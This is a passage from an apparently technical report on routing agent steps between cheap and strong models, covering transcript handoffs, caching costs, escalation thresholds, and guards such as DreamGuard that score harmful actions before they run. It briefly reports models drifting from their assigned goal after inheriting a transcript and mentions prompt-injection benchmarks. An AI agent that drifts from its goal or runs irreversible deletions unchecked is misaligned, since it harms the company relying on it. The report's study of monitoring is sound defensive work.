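The goal can shift in the same way. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave models the record of a simulated run in which the goal changed at step 16. Most drifted from the goal they should have followed, including several that hardly drifted when they did the earlier steps themselves. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking and GPT-5.1 did not drift in any of their five runs each.

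Inheriting the weaker model's transcript does less harm in some kinds of work. Ganz and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user reveals the requirements a few at a time. With the full transcript, the stronger Claude model recovered 86% of the gap, because only the model that wrote the last reply had all the requirements. On BrowseComp questions, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 96%, and the pages that the weaker model had already found saved it about three steps. Search results are safer to inherit than a theory about a bug, which can mislead the next model if it is wrong.

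Real cascades may fare worse than these figures suggest. Ganz and colleagues switched at fixed points, regardless of how the run was going. A cascade that uses failure probability to decide when to escalate does so when something has gone wrong, so the transcripts it passes on contain more mistakes. Switching later also helped less. For the Claude pair, early switches recovered 57% of the gap, while late ones recovered 39%.

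### Choosing what to pass

The log helped the second agent in *Handoff Debt* but hurt it in *The Handoff Tax*. Two differences between the experiments may explain this. First, KC and Budathoki's predecessor and successors had similar abilities, so the successor had little to lose by adopting the predecessor's approach. Choi and colleagues found that the effect of an inherited history closely tracked the difference in ability between the two models. Second, KC and Budathoki presented the log as historical evidence and told the successor to check the files before relying on it. Ganz and colleagues presented the transcript to the strong model as its own past, and even when they notified it of the switch, they asked it only to continue the task.

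The direction of the switch also matters. Choi and colleagues turned their results into a rule for runs that switch several times. The system summarises the weak model's parts of the history, but not the strong model's, when the strong model takes over, and passes everything unchanged when the weak model does. The rule beat always passing the full history in all 16 combinations of four model pairs, two kinds of task and two starting orders, by 0.6 to 18.6 points.

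Following that rule at step 31 could hide a mistake. The fast model's summary would probably repeat its wrong conclusion that 2,000 customers have no recent orders, and it would omit the one piece of evidence that could have exposed the error. Removing the whole transcript is safer in one respect, because the stronger model would have to compile the list of unused accounts again and might find the missing rows. But that could take 20 steps instead of one.

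A compromise is to send a short summary along with the exact deletion command, the queries that produced the list of accounts, and the raw results of those queries. The strong tier would receive the facts without most of the cheap tier's interpretation, and instructing it to check those facts before approving anything would follow KC and Budathoki's practice. This may work better, but that is a guess from the results above, because in all of those experiments a mistake only lowered a score.

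### Advice on the way back

Good advice doesn't help if the executor ignores or misunderstands it. Sowietzki and colleagues measured ignored advice by classifying failures, but they didn't count misunderstandings separately, so the risk that an executor misreads advice has been argued for but not measured.

Anthropic's recommended prompt is meant to reduce both problems. It instructs the executor to give the advice serious weight and to depart from it only if a step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts it. It also warns that when the executor's own test passes, this doesn't show the advice is wrong, because the test may not cover what the advice is about. If the executor has evidence against the advice, it should present the conflict in a second call instead of quietly choosing a side. Without these instructions, an executor that relies on its list of accounts in the database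 run might treat the list as evidence against a warning about the list.

The advice can also arrive incomplete, because a developer can cap the length of the advisor's output, including its thinking. In Anthropic's tests on hard reasoning problems, a cap of 2,048 tokens cut the average output to about a seventh of its uncapped length and truncated almost no calls, while a cap of 1,024 tokens truncated about one call in ten. The executor receives a notice that the advice is incomplete but carries on. The part cut off could contain a warning about missing rows, so it would be safer for a company to treat truncated advice on a deletion as no advice.

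Software that enforces a consultation can confirm that it took place, but not always whether the advisor objected. With the newest Opus models as advisor, the advice comes back encrypted, so the executor can use it but the developer's program can't read it. A developer can use Opus 4.8 instead, which returns plain text, but the program would still have to interpret free prose. For an irreversible command, the verdict format of Wei and colleagues fits better, because a program can refuse to run the command unless the verdict is true.

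### Why the first call to another model costs so much

When a model reads a transcript, it computes a large set of numbers for each token. The prompt cache stores these numbers so that the next call only has to process what is new. Because the numbers depend on the model's weights, a different model usually has to read the transcript from the beginning. *Model Routing Enters Agent Sessions* notes that Anthropic lists a change of model among the causes of a cache miss. In an unusual exception, the two versions of one model in Li and colleagues' experiments could share a cache.

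Suppose the transcript is 100,000 tokens long by step 31, the strong tier's input price is $4 per million tokens, and writing to the cache costs 1.25 times that. Reading the transcript into the strong tier's cache then costs

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{\$4}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 1.25 = \$0.50$$

before the model has written a word. If a cached read costs a tenth of the input price, a model that already had the transcript in its cache would pay $0.04.

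For a single consultation, the company should skip the cache and pay the plain input price of $0.40. Anthropic advises turning on the advisor's cache only if the executor will call the advisor about three times or more. With the prices above, even a second call may not justify caching. Suppose the transcript has 5,000 tokens at the first call and 100,000 at the second. Input for the two calls would cost $0.42 without caching and $0.50 with it, because the second call can reuse only the first 5,000 tokens and the company pays the higher write price for the rest.

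The cost of escalating therefore grows with the length of the run. The 5 cents assumed in the earlier examples covers reading about 10,000 tokens into the cache. At 50 cents, escalating the deletion is still worthwhile because it saves $60 on average. But a reversible edit with a $5 loss now needs an improvement of 10 percentage points to justify the call, up from 1 point at 5 cents. Long transcripts therefore strengthen the case for reserving the strong tier for irreversible steps.

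Passing less text reduces the cost too. In Ganz and colleagues' experiments, each Opus step cost 2.2 times as much when Opus received the full transcript as when it received Haiku's summary. Runs were also cheaper with Haiku's summaries than with Opus's own, probably in part because Opus had to read the entire transcript at its own price to summarise it.

Abnormal, a company that runs its own coding agent, avoids the problem by never switching models within a session. A language model reads each request and, for about one cent, chooses a model, a reasoning effort and the matching coding program for the whole run. Abnormal's reasons include reusing the cache and keeping the history of tool calls consistent. Its average cost per run fell by 68% after the change, but most of the saving may come from using cheaper models, because the earlier runs used an expensive one by default. The figure also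 compares two different periods, and Abnormal gives no success rates with it. Because the model is chosen before step 1, the agent can't switch to a stronger one for a deletion at step 31.

Advice is a middle option between these approaches. The executor keeps its cache during a consultation because the advice enters its transcript as one more tool result. The company pays for the advisor to read the transcript, but the executor doesn't have to reread it.

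### Returning control

Cascades differ in how long the stronger model keeps control after a takeover. *LEASH* never returns control to the fast model, AgentCollab limits the number of steps the stronger model takes, and Wei and colleagues' cascade decides again after every step which model has control.

Staying with the stronger model for the rest of the run is simple because it takes only one handoff, but the company then pays that model's price for every remaining lookup. Returning to the fast model after one step minimizes the stronger model's work, but the problem may not be solved yet. A compromise is to let the stronger model work up to a set limit, with a rule for what happens if it reaches the limit without solving the problem. Giving the task back to the fast model that got stuck may be acceptable for a search, but if an irreversible step is still pending, the agent should stop and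 ask someone.

Prompt caching makes it economical to keep the strong tier for more than one step at a time. Once it has read the 100,000 tokens for 50 cents, each further step costs about 4 cents to read them from the cache and half a cent to store another 1,000 tokens, so ten extra steps add about 45 cents in reading costs. Returning to the strong tier after the cache has expired would cost another 50 cents. The advisor's cache lasts five minutes or an hour, depending on the setting. If the strong tier returns within that time, only the steps it missed are charged at full price, so a short absence costs little.

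Handing work back to the weaker model can succeed. Ganz and colleagues also tested this direction, with the stronger model starting and the weaker one finishing. Haiku then solved 65.6% of the tasks at $0.51 each, compared with 54.6% at $0.41 for Haiku alone and 75.8% at $0.85 for Opus alone. With only Opus's edited files and no transcript, Haiku solved 60.9% at $0.59 each, because it needed more steps to reconstruct what Opus had been doing. The GPT pair also did worse without the transcript. So the weaker model should receive everything the stronger one wrote, which agrees with the results of Choi and colleagues.

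A router can fail to account for the stakes when it returns control to the fast model. *Model Routing Enters Agent Sessions* describes a bug report about a router that rated each message by its difficulty. After a strong model had spent several turns restructuring a program, the user wrote "looks good, commit it". The router rated this as easy and sent it to a model with half a billion parameters, which replied with pleasantries and didn't commit the changes. The mistake was harmless, but the same rule would also send "fine, delete them" to the cheapest model available.

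#### Separate thresholds for going up and coming down

If the cascade uses one threshold in both directions, small changes in the score can make control switch back and forth between the tiers, which engineers call flapping. Suppose a monitor's scores on seven consecutive steps are 0.72, 0.68, 0.71, 0.66, 0.73, 0.45 and 0.28. With a single threshold of 0.70, the strong tier takes the steps that follow the first, third and fifth scores, and control switches six times.

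The usual remedy is hysteresis, a higher threshold for escalating than for returning control. A thermostat does the same when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If the cascade escalates at 0.70 but returns control only below 0.40, the strong tier takes over after the first score and keeps control until the last. Control then switches only twice, but the strong tier takes six steps instead of three. Wei and colleagues mention hysteresis and a limit on recovery steps when they introduce their cascade, but the method they describe has a single threshold for judging that the agent is stuck.

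It isn't clear how much harm flapping between models does. Every handoff can lose information, and a transcript that alternates between two models mixes their habits. But AgentCollab nearly matched its large model on web research despite switching very often. The case for two thresholds therefore rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence, though they take almost no effort to add.

Hysteresis suits a signal such as being stuck, which builds up and fades over several steps, but the stakes can jump from almost nothing to $10,000 and back in two steps. For the deletion, it makes sense for the strong tier to return control after it has approved or replaced the command and checked the result. If it finds that the list of accounts is incomplete, the cheap tier can then repeat the query from step 22. The strong tier's explanation has to stay in the transcript, or the cheap tier may produce the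 same list again.

### When the strong tier does not answer

According to Anthropic's documentation, a call to the advisor can fail because the advisor is overloaded, reaches its rate limit, times out or is unavailable. It can also fail because the transcript is too long for the advisor or the executor has used up the number of calls that the developer allows. In every case, the executor receives the error and continues without further advice. The request still counts as a success, so a program that checks only for failed requests will not detect the error. But if the executor itself hits a rate limit, the request fails and the run stops.

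This is the right default for most steps, because a company wouldn't want 34 lookups to stop whenever a larger model is busy. For a deletion, however, it removes the protection the cascade is meant to provide. Hemadri and colleagues' router has a similar weakness, because it runs the small model's proposal once the budget for large-model calls is gone, whatever the risk score. An agent that uses up those calls on difficult logs may have none left when it reaches step 31.

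Whether to wait depends on the same comparison as whether to escalate. If $w$ is the cost of the delay, waiting for the strong tier is better than going ahead when

$$(p - q) \times L > c + w$$

For the deletion, the left-hand side is $60 and $c$ is 50 cents, so the agent should accept a delay that costs up to $59.50. If an untidy database costs the company $5 an hour, the agent should wait almost 12 hours before running the deletion unchecked. For the log at step 12, the left-hand side is 1.6 cents, so the agent should carry on at once.

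If only 2% of calls fail and the executor goes ahead each time, the average loss per deletion rises by 2% of $60, or $1.20, which is more than twice the price of a call. Failures are also likely to cluster, because when the strong tier is overloaded, every agent that relies on it may lose its check at the same time.

Waiting has costs besides lost time:

- The list of accounts can go out of date. A customer on it may place an order during the delay, so the agent has to run its queries again before it deletes anything.
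- The prompt caches can expire, and both models then have to read the transcript again at full price.
- If the database software has already begun the deletion and is holding it open for approval, it may lock the table and block other users. It is better to hold the command before it starts.

The agent can reduce the delay by continuing with steps that don't depend on the deletion, such as drafting its report, but it should not do anything that assumes the records are gone.

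Waiting also helps only if the cause is temporary. If the advisor is overloaded or the call times out, the agent can try again after a pause. If the transcript is too long, the company has to shorten what it sends or choose a model that accepts more text. This error is most likely late in a run, which is when the deletion comes. The developer's program can also reserve a separate allowance of calls for irreversible steps, in case the agent uses up the rest.

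The wait should also have a limit, after which the question goes to a person. The agent shouldn't treat a timeout as permission to delete, since nobody has checked the command. Sometimes delay is the greater danger, for instance when the irreversible step would stop a faulty program from sending out payments. If those payments cost the company $1,000 a minute, a $60 saving justifies less than four seconds of waiting, so the fast model should act.

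## Choosing the two tiers and working out whether the cascade pays

A company can avoid most of the cost of a handoff by using one model for both tiers and having it think longer on escalated steps. But a larger model can supply knowledge and skill that longer thinking doesn't, so the choice depends on whether the cheap tier fails because it thinks too briefly or because it lacks that knowledge and skill. The company also has to check that the cascade costs less than using the stronger tier for every step.

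### A larger model or longer thinking

Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they think and how many tool calls they make. Anthropic's *Effort* documentation lists several models, including Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, that let a developer change this setting partway through a conversation without losing the prompt cache. At the list prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, re-reading a 100,000-token transcript from Opus 5.5's cache costs 2 cents, while loading it when Opus 5.5 takes over from another model costs 50 cents.

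To keep the cache, the developer must change the effort setting in a message, because changing it for the whole request can invalidate the cache. Haiku 5.5 rejects a mid-conversation change when thinking is off, and Sonnet 5.5 rejects one in the mode where it replies without thinking first. On these models, the cheap tier should therefore run at low effort with thinking on.

Extra thinking helps more with some problems than others. *GIM* (2026) scored models at several thinking levels on a common scale of ability. Raising the thinking level from medium to high increased scores by 0.26 units on logical reasoning and 0.22 on quantitative reasoning, but by only 0.12 to 0.13 on world knowledge and spatial problems. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that thinking made a negligible difference to factual recall. On simple reasoning tasks, most of the benefit disappeared in models with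 more than 4 to 8 billion parameters.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives a theoretical reason, using facts that can't be inferred from general patterns, such as a person's birthday. A model that has learned nothing about the birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, even after an hour of thought, because more computation only reworks what the model already contains. A larger model may have learned the date. The argument covers only thinking, but an agent can also look facts up, and Anthropic notes that Claude may make more tool calls at higher effort.

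In the database run, the import log at step 12 contains all the information needed to solve the problem, so longer thinking may be enough. Catching the truncated query at step 22 may depend on knowing how the database program works. Suppose it returns at most 1,000 rows by default. A model that doesn't know this could study the rows at length without realizing that a count of exactly 1,000 is suspicious.

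Researchers have also built routers that choose the effort for each step. The router in *ARES* (2026) predicts the lowest effort at which the agent will complete the step. With it, the agent used up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens than at high effort throughout and succeeded nearly as often. At low effort throughout, the agent did much worse. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to vary its own depth of thought in the household game ALFWorld. The model succeeded in 92.5% of games using about 1,700 tokens. A version that always thought at the deepest level succeeded in 86.5% using about 4,600, but it was trained separately, which may explain some of the difference.

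These systems set effort by difficulty, and so does the prompt in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026). It asks a model to pick the lowest level that will still solve its task and tells it that thinking longer on an easy task "buys nothing". That advice is wrong for the deletion at step 31, because the model could use the extra thought to check where the list of accounts came from.

### What small models can already do with tools

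If the strong tier is a larger model, a designer needs to know where the small one falls short. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 30 tasks written for the study. The tasks are in six groups of increasing difficulty, and all use the same eight simple tools on an invented database. The table compares GPT-5 with gemma4:26b, the best of the open models overall.

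| Kind of task | gemma4:26b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80% |
| One tool call | 100% | 98% |
| Two calls, the second using the first's result | 73% | 82% |
| Choosing what to do from an intermediate result | 53% | 51% |
| Combining sources that may conflict | 40% | 42% |
| Long plans under lasting constraints | 0% | 10% |

Small models make single calls reliably, and one with 4 billion parameters passed 96% of the single-call tasks. Overall, gemma4:26b matched GPT-5 at about a third of the price on a rented processor and a fifteenth on a desktop Mac. GPT-5's low score in the top row is weak evidence of its ability, because all its failures came from one task where a keyword check didn't match its paraphrases. With about 45 attempts per row, the differences in the middle three rows could also be due to chance.

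Moving a task to the larger model therefore helps less than the task's difficulty suggests. On tasks that required making a choice based on an intermediate result, both models failed about half the time, so $p - q$ was close to zero and escalation would have gained almost nothing. GPT-5 had a clear advantage on the long plans, but it still failed nine times in ten. It was the only large model in the main comparison, and a newer one might do better.

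The two models also failed in visibly different ways. On the long plans, gemma4:26b ran out of steps in 41% of attempts and tried to call nonexistent tools in 36%, both of which a monitor can easily detect. GPT-5 more often gave up partway or wrote a plan without carrying it out. The deletion at step 31 would show none of these signs, because it takes a single tool call, which small models almost always get right. Deciding whether to delete requires acting on an intermediate result, which neither model did well.

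Longer thinking is also not always a good substitute for a larger model. Karmakar and Chatterjee switched thinking off in three Qwen3 models on the tasks with two linked calls. Pass rates fell by 9 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 12 for the 14-billion one, but rose by 12 for the 32-billion one. They think the largest model already knew what to do and used up its output allowance on thinking. Each group contains only five tasks, so other tasks might give a different pattern.

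### The break-even share

A router costs money on every step it judges, and it saves money only on steps that the cheap tier takes. Let $J$ be the router's cost per step, $S$ and $C$ the cost per step of the strong and cheap tiers, and $f$ the share of steps that the cheap tier takes. The cascade then costs $J + fC + (1-f)S$ per step, and the strong tier alone costs $S$. The cascade is cheaper when

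$$f > \frac{J}{S - C}$$

Tangedipalli and Singh (2026), in *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?*, recommend calculating what share of steps the cheap tier must take to break even before building anything. Suppose the router costs 1 cent per step and the strong tier costs 10 cents. If the cheap tier costs 2 cents, it must take at least 12.5% of the steps. At 8 cents, it must take at least 50%. At 9.5 cents, it would have to take 200%, so the cascade would always cost more than using the strong tier alone.

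The formula assumes that a step costs the same whether or not the strong tier has just taken over. If there are $h$ handoffs per step on average and each adds $H$ to the bill, the condition becomes

$$f > \frac{J + hH}{S - C}$$

One 50-cent handoff in a 40-step run adds 1.25 cents per step. In some cascades, the cheap tier drafts every action before the router decides, so the company pays for the draft even when the strong tier replaces it. If handoffs cost nothing, the break-even share in these cascades is $(J + C)/S$. The table shows each effect separately, with $J$ at 1 cent and $S$ at 10 cents.

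| Cheap tier's cost per step | Basic formula | With one 50-cent handoff in 40 steps | With a draft at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 12.5% | 28% | 30% |
| $0.08 | 50% | 112.5% (impossible) | 90% |
| $0.095 | 200% (impossible) | 450% (impossible) | 105% (impossible) |

A single handoff rules out the 8-cent model. With the 2-cent model, the company can afford four separate one-step handoffs per run, but a fifth makes the cascade more expensive than the strong tier alone. The cheap tier's cost should also include repeated attempts. Business Standard pointed out in August 2026 that a small model may fail several times before the system escalates, and that the extra calls can cancel the saving.

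### Switchyard's escalation router

Switchyard, an open-source NVIDIA library, divides an agent's calls between models. Its escalation router, described in NVIDIA's *Escalation-Router Routing*, starts every conversation on the cheap model. From the third turn on, a judge language model checks before each call whether the run is in "sustained, recoverable trouble", such as repeated errors, loops or false progress. By default, one positive verdict moves the conversation to the strong model for the rest of the task, and the judge stops running.

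Tangedipalli and Singh tested this design for LangChain, which makes software for building agents. In their settings it is labeled the LLM classifier in escalation mode, though NVIDIA uses "LLM classifier" for a router that predicts how hard a request is. The one they tested monitors the run and can move it permanently to the strong model, as the escalation router does. They required two bad verdicts in a row before the switch, instead of one. The cheap model was Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, the strong model was Claude Opus 4.8, and the judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table gives results for 145 tasks in customer support, incident investigation and office automation.

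| Arrangement | Tasks completed correctly | Cost for all 145 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron alone | 77.7% | $0.72 |
| Nemotron, with escalation to Opus | 80.0% | $3.00 |
| Opus alone | 86.0% | $11.45 |

The cascade cost 74% less than Opus alone and was six points less accurate. Opus handled 7% of the calls but accounted for 68% of the cost. The judge accounted for another 21%, twice as much as the model it monitored.

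By the basic formula, the cheap model had to take only 6% of the calls for the cascade to break even, and it took 93%. But the same average prices predict a total of about $2.10, and the actual total was $3.00. The gap arose because an Opus call cost 3.2 cents in the cascade, compared with roughly 1.3 cents when Opus did everything. Tasks that escalate are probably longer than average, and Opus has to read the transcript from the beginning. A company that budgets from average prices will tend to underestimate the bill. The bill also varied from $2.16 to $3.61 between runs of the same tasks, depending on how often the judge escalated.

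It isn't clear that the cascade did better than Nemotron alone. It scored 2.3 points higher, less than the 2.7 points by which results varied between runs, and cost four times as much. Tangedipalli and Singh acknowledge this, but reply that a company doesn't know in advance which requests will be hard, and that the small gap between the two models limited how much the router could help. Their reply is partly convincing, but it doesn't show that the judge found the hard requests.

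Even taking the scores at face value, the cascade is the best of the three options only if a failed task costs the company between 68 and 97 cents. The cascade costs $2.28 more than Nemotron alone and completes about 3.3 more tasks, or 68 cents for each failure avoided. Opus costs $8.45 more than the cascade and completes about 8.7 more tasks, or 97 cents for each failure avoided. Nemotron alone is therefore the best choice if a failure costs less than 68 cents, and Opus is the best if it costs more than 97 cents.

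The companies involved have an interest in the result. LangChain labels the article "Partner", NVIDIA makes both the router and the cheap model, and NVIDIA's announcement of Switchyard mentions LangChain's test, according to Business Standard. Business Standard also reports NVIDIA's claim, based on internal benchmarks, of frontier-level accuracy at roughly a third of the cost of Opus 4.8. LangChain found a larger saving, but its six-point loss doesn't support the claim about accuracy.

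The escalation router would be unlikely to stop the deletion in the database run. The judge checks for trouble that is persistent and recoverable, and the deletion is neither. At step 31, the judge rules before the cheap model has written the deletion command. By default it gets the last 14 messages, each cut to 300 characters. If every step adds two messages, these cover only seven steps, so the truncated query at step 22 is out of view. If the judge times out, the cheap model takes the step anyway.

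### One strong model at low effort

A company could instead use one strong model for everything and run it at lower effort. It would have one prompt to tune and one cache to maintain, with no router to train and no handoffs. The strong model would also take every consequential step, since there would be no trigger to miss one.

Anthropic has published results that favour this approach, though it sells all the models involved. For *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, Lehrburger (2026) built an agent that must approve each insurance claim, deny it, or pass it to a supervisor or the fraud unit. He ran several arrangements twice each on the same ten invented claims, giving 20 decisions per arrangement.

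| Arrangement | Correct decisions out of 20 | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 11 | $0.019 |
| Haiku 4.5 with an Opus 5 advisor | 16 | $0.111 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 17 | $0.050 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with an Opus 5 advisor | 16 | $0.063 |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort | 20 | $0.050 |
| Opus 5, low effort | 20 | $0.121 |

Sonnet at medium effort made no mistakes and cost less than half as much as Haiku with an advisor. Opus at low effort cost only a cent more than Haiku with an advisor. Better caching later cut Sonnet's cost to about 2 cents per claim, still without a mistake. The sample is tiny, and Lehrburger recommends around 50 cases and five trials before choosing an arrangement for real use.

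Martin reports that on CursorBench, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched the older Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Part of that saving came from lower prices for cached text, but Fable 5.1 would have cost about 40% less even at the old prices.

But low effort is not always enough. On a set of 50 very hard coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort, for about three and a half times the cost. Martin also warns that if the effort is too low, Claude may answer from the first search result instead of the third and skip a check it would normally make. In the database run, that could mean accepting the truncated table and deleting the records without checking further.

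Price changes since Lehrburger's test also favour cascades. Haiku 4.5 cost half as much per token as Sonnet 5. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5 and a fortieth as much as Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5's price rises fivefold above that length, so the advantage shrinks on long runs.

The next table gives the cost of the database run at these list prices, assuming the transcript starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per step, the model writes 500 tokens per step, and the cache never expires.

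| Arrangement | Cost of the 40-step run |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 throughout | $0.03 |
| Haiku 5.5, with Opus 5.5 checking the deletion | $0.20 |
| Sonnet 5.5 throughout | $0.44 |
| Opus 5.5 throughout | $0.87 |

If low effort halved Opus's output, its run would still cost about 67 cents, because more than half of the original bill is for storing and re-reading the transcript. Haiku with a single check is therefore the cheapest arrangement that uses a strong model at the deletion. But the check costs only 67 cents less than running Opus throughout, and an error would cost $10,000. Running Opus throughout is worth the extra money if it lowers the chance of a wrong deletion by 0.007 percentage points more than the check does, for example by noticing the missing rows at step 22. Most runs contain no such deletion, though, and the cascade is cheaper for those.

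A company could also combine the two approaches by running Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 at low effort and raising the effort before each irreversible command. This would keep the cache and the full transcript, and could restore some of the checking that the model leaves out at low effort. The published effort results don't cover this arrangement.

### Where the lost accuracy falls

An average score counts every mistake equally, but Lehrburger lists the claims that each arrangement got wrong. Under the company's rules, five of the ten claims should have gone to a supervisor or the fraud unit. Haiku and Sonnet with an Opus advisor each made four mistakes in 20 decisions, all on those five claims. So each was right 80% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time on the claims that needed review.

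The cheaper model had decided these claims without asking for advice. Lehrburger concludes that the advisor works best when an inexpensive signal, such as a fraud score or a payout above a certain amount, triggers the consultation. A payout threshold depends on the stakes, and ordinary code can apply it without estimating how likely the model is to be wrong.

Another of his arrangements had Haiku gather the facts and Sonnet make every decision. It cost about 2 cents per claim and got 18 of 20 right, including every claim that needed review. Both mistakes were wrongful denials of the same valid claim, because the shortened rules given to Sonnet left out an exception. A customer can appeal a denial, but it may be impossible to recover money paid on a fraudulent claim.

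Tangedipalli and Singh give only an overall accuracy figure for each arrangement, so the six lost points could have come from any of the tasks. The cheaper arrangement saves $8.45 but fails about nine more tasks in 145. If each extra failure is a lookup that the agent repeats for 20 cents, the company still saves almost $7. But if one in every thousand of those failures is a $10,000 deletion, they cost $10 each on average, and the company loses an average of nearly $80 every time it runs the 145 tasks.

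## Testing whether the cascade catches consequential steps

The triggers described so far learned to predict whether an agent is stuck, has finished a milestone or will fail its run, or whether a step in a proof is wrong. None of these labels records how much harm an error would do, so a good score on them doesn't show that a trigger will flag a consequential step such as a deletion. The high recall of Wei and colleagues' Stuck Monitor, for example, measures only the share of stuck steps it catches.

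These signals might still catch some consequential steps by accident. For example, a small model's uncertainty might rise before a dangerous command and trigger the handoff. A company can find out only by testing the trigger on steps labelled by how consequential they are. Such labels are scarce, though three projects from 2026 come close to having them.

### Scoring harm before an action runs

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard that scores each proposed action, then passes, holds or blocks it. The guard doesn't call a stronger model, but a cascade could send every held action to one.

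DreamGuard's motivating example is an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each operation looks routine, but the last one exposes confidential data. DreamGuard therefore keeps a summary of the run, a fixed-size set of numbers that a small network updates at every step. Given a proposed action, it predicts the summary that would follow and calculates two scores from that prediction. One score estimates whether the action would do immediate harm, and the other estimates whether the run is heading towards harm.

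To train the scores, Lin and colleagues marked every step whose action would cause a concrete harmful outcome if it ran. A language model proposed the labels, and two people reviewed them. For the second score, the steps shortly before the first harmful one also get a label, which shrinks with distance. A step $k$ steps earlier gets

$$e^{-(k-1)/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ sets how fast the label fades. If $\rho$ is 2, the three steps before the harm get 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

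DreamGuard averages the second score in two ways, once over the whole run with more weight on recent steps and once over a short window. It then combines both averages with the score for immediate harm. Leaving out the fitted weights, the rule for three scores $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

$$S = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)(1-c)$$

Scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 give about 0.50, so several weak warnings can add up to one that stops the run.

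Lin and colleagues set the threshold using only safe runs. They take the highest score in each run and choose the threshold so that only a target share of runs exceed it. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 highest scores. This limits false alarms as long as new runs resemble the old ones. It doesn't limit how many harmful actions get through or account for how much harm each would do, so it is not the threshold that the escalation inequality gives.

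The table compares DreamGuard with three other guards. Each cell gives recall (the share of unsafe runs in which the guard intervened), then the share of safe runs in which it raised a false alarm.

| Guard | SafetyDrift | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench | ASSE-Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 96.3% / 3.7% | 76.9% / 29.4% | 74.2% / 13.6% | 77.2% / 9.8% |
| TRACES | 96.3% / 33.3% | 35.0% / 20.0% | 16.2% / 21.8% | 72.8% / 36.1% |
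| PolicyGuard | 22.2% / 66.7% | 36.8% / 24.7% | 54.4% / 1.9% | 85.1% / 32.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.7% / 77.8% | 67.4% / 6.3% | 16.3% / 0.0% | 42.7% / 1.2% |

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on only one benchmark, SafetyDrift, which contains runs in which risk builds up over several steps. On the other three benchmarks, recall fell by about 20 points. False alarms rose to 29% on AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in what the agent reads. They suggest recalibrating the guard on data from the setting where it will be used, which seems essential.

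The SafetyDrift result is also based on few runs. Every figure in that column is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests the test had about 27 unsafe runs and 27 safe ones. DreamGuard would then have missed one unsafe run and raised one false alarm.

Timing also matters for a cascade. On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard nearly always intervened before the harmful step, by 3.6 steps on average. In the database run, that would mean calling the strong tier around step 27, before there is a deletion command to judge. On ASSE-Security, which covers leaked data and misused credentials, DreamGuard intervened before the harmful step in only 35% of unsafe runs. The other interventions came either at the harmful step, which is still soon enough, or after it, which is too late. The published figures don't separate the two.

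DreamGuard's labels are the closest so far to labels of stakes, but they mix stakes with correctness. Presumably, a command that deletes unused accounts would be labelled safe, and the same command would be labelled harmful if it was based on a truncated query. To tell the two apart, the guard would have to detect the truncation, which is the kind of error the strong tier is there to find. A cascade only has to recognise that both commands are irreversible deletions and escalate them.

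In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 72.9% and the agent had a 90.4% rate on useful work, the best combination among the guards that Lin and colleagues tried. Its main practical advantage is speed. A call takes about 25 milliseconds, while GuardAgent, which reasons with a large language model, takes 5 to 7 seconds. DreamGuard is fast enough that a company could run it on all 40 steps.

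### Predicting what a command will do

*Agentic Router* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates network switches through typed commands. In its example, a switch has lost its connection to one neighbouring router. The command `clear bgp *` would restore that connection, but it resets the connections to every neighbour, which can briefly cut off working parts of the network. The command is valid and easy to write, and it may even do what the operator asked.

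The agent drafts five commands, and a small model predicts how the switch would respond to each. From that prediction, the system calculates a usefulness score $r$ and a risk score $\rho$ (unrelated to the $\rho$ in DreamGuard), where risk means irreversible or highly disruptive changes. It then runs the command with the highest value of

$$r - \lambda\rho$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resetting everything scores 0.90 for usefulness and 0.80 for risk, and resetting the one connection scores 0.85 and 0.10. With no weight on risk, the agent resets everything. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are 0.50 and 0.80, and it resets the one connection.

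The risk score is trained on 300 records of executed commands that people labelled for usefulness and risk, so it learns about stakes directly, unlike the failure-based routers. But Chen and colleagues didn't test the risk score by itself. They measured how often the chosen command completed the task over a sequence of 140 requests, and their full system did best with each of the three sizes of drafting model. A disruptive command such as `clear bgp *` would count as a success if the check looks only at whether the lost connection came back. The results therefore don't show whether the risk penalty ever prevented a disruptive command.

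The formula also ranks the drafts only against each other, so if all five are disruptive, the agent still runs the top-ranked one. A cascade would need a limit on $\rho$ itself, so that the strong tier reviews any draft above the limit before it runs.

After a failure, the agent may run the remaining drafts in order until one works, because it learns from the results. These can include drafts that the risk score had pushed down the list. This is a sensible way to gather data on test equipment, but on a live network it could cause the outage that the risk penalty is meant to prevent.

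### Whether models respond to stakes themselves

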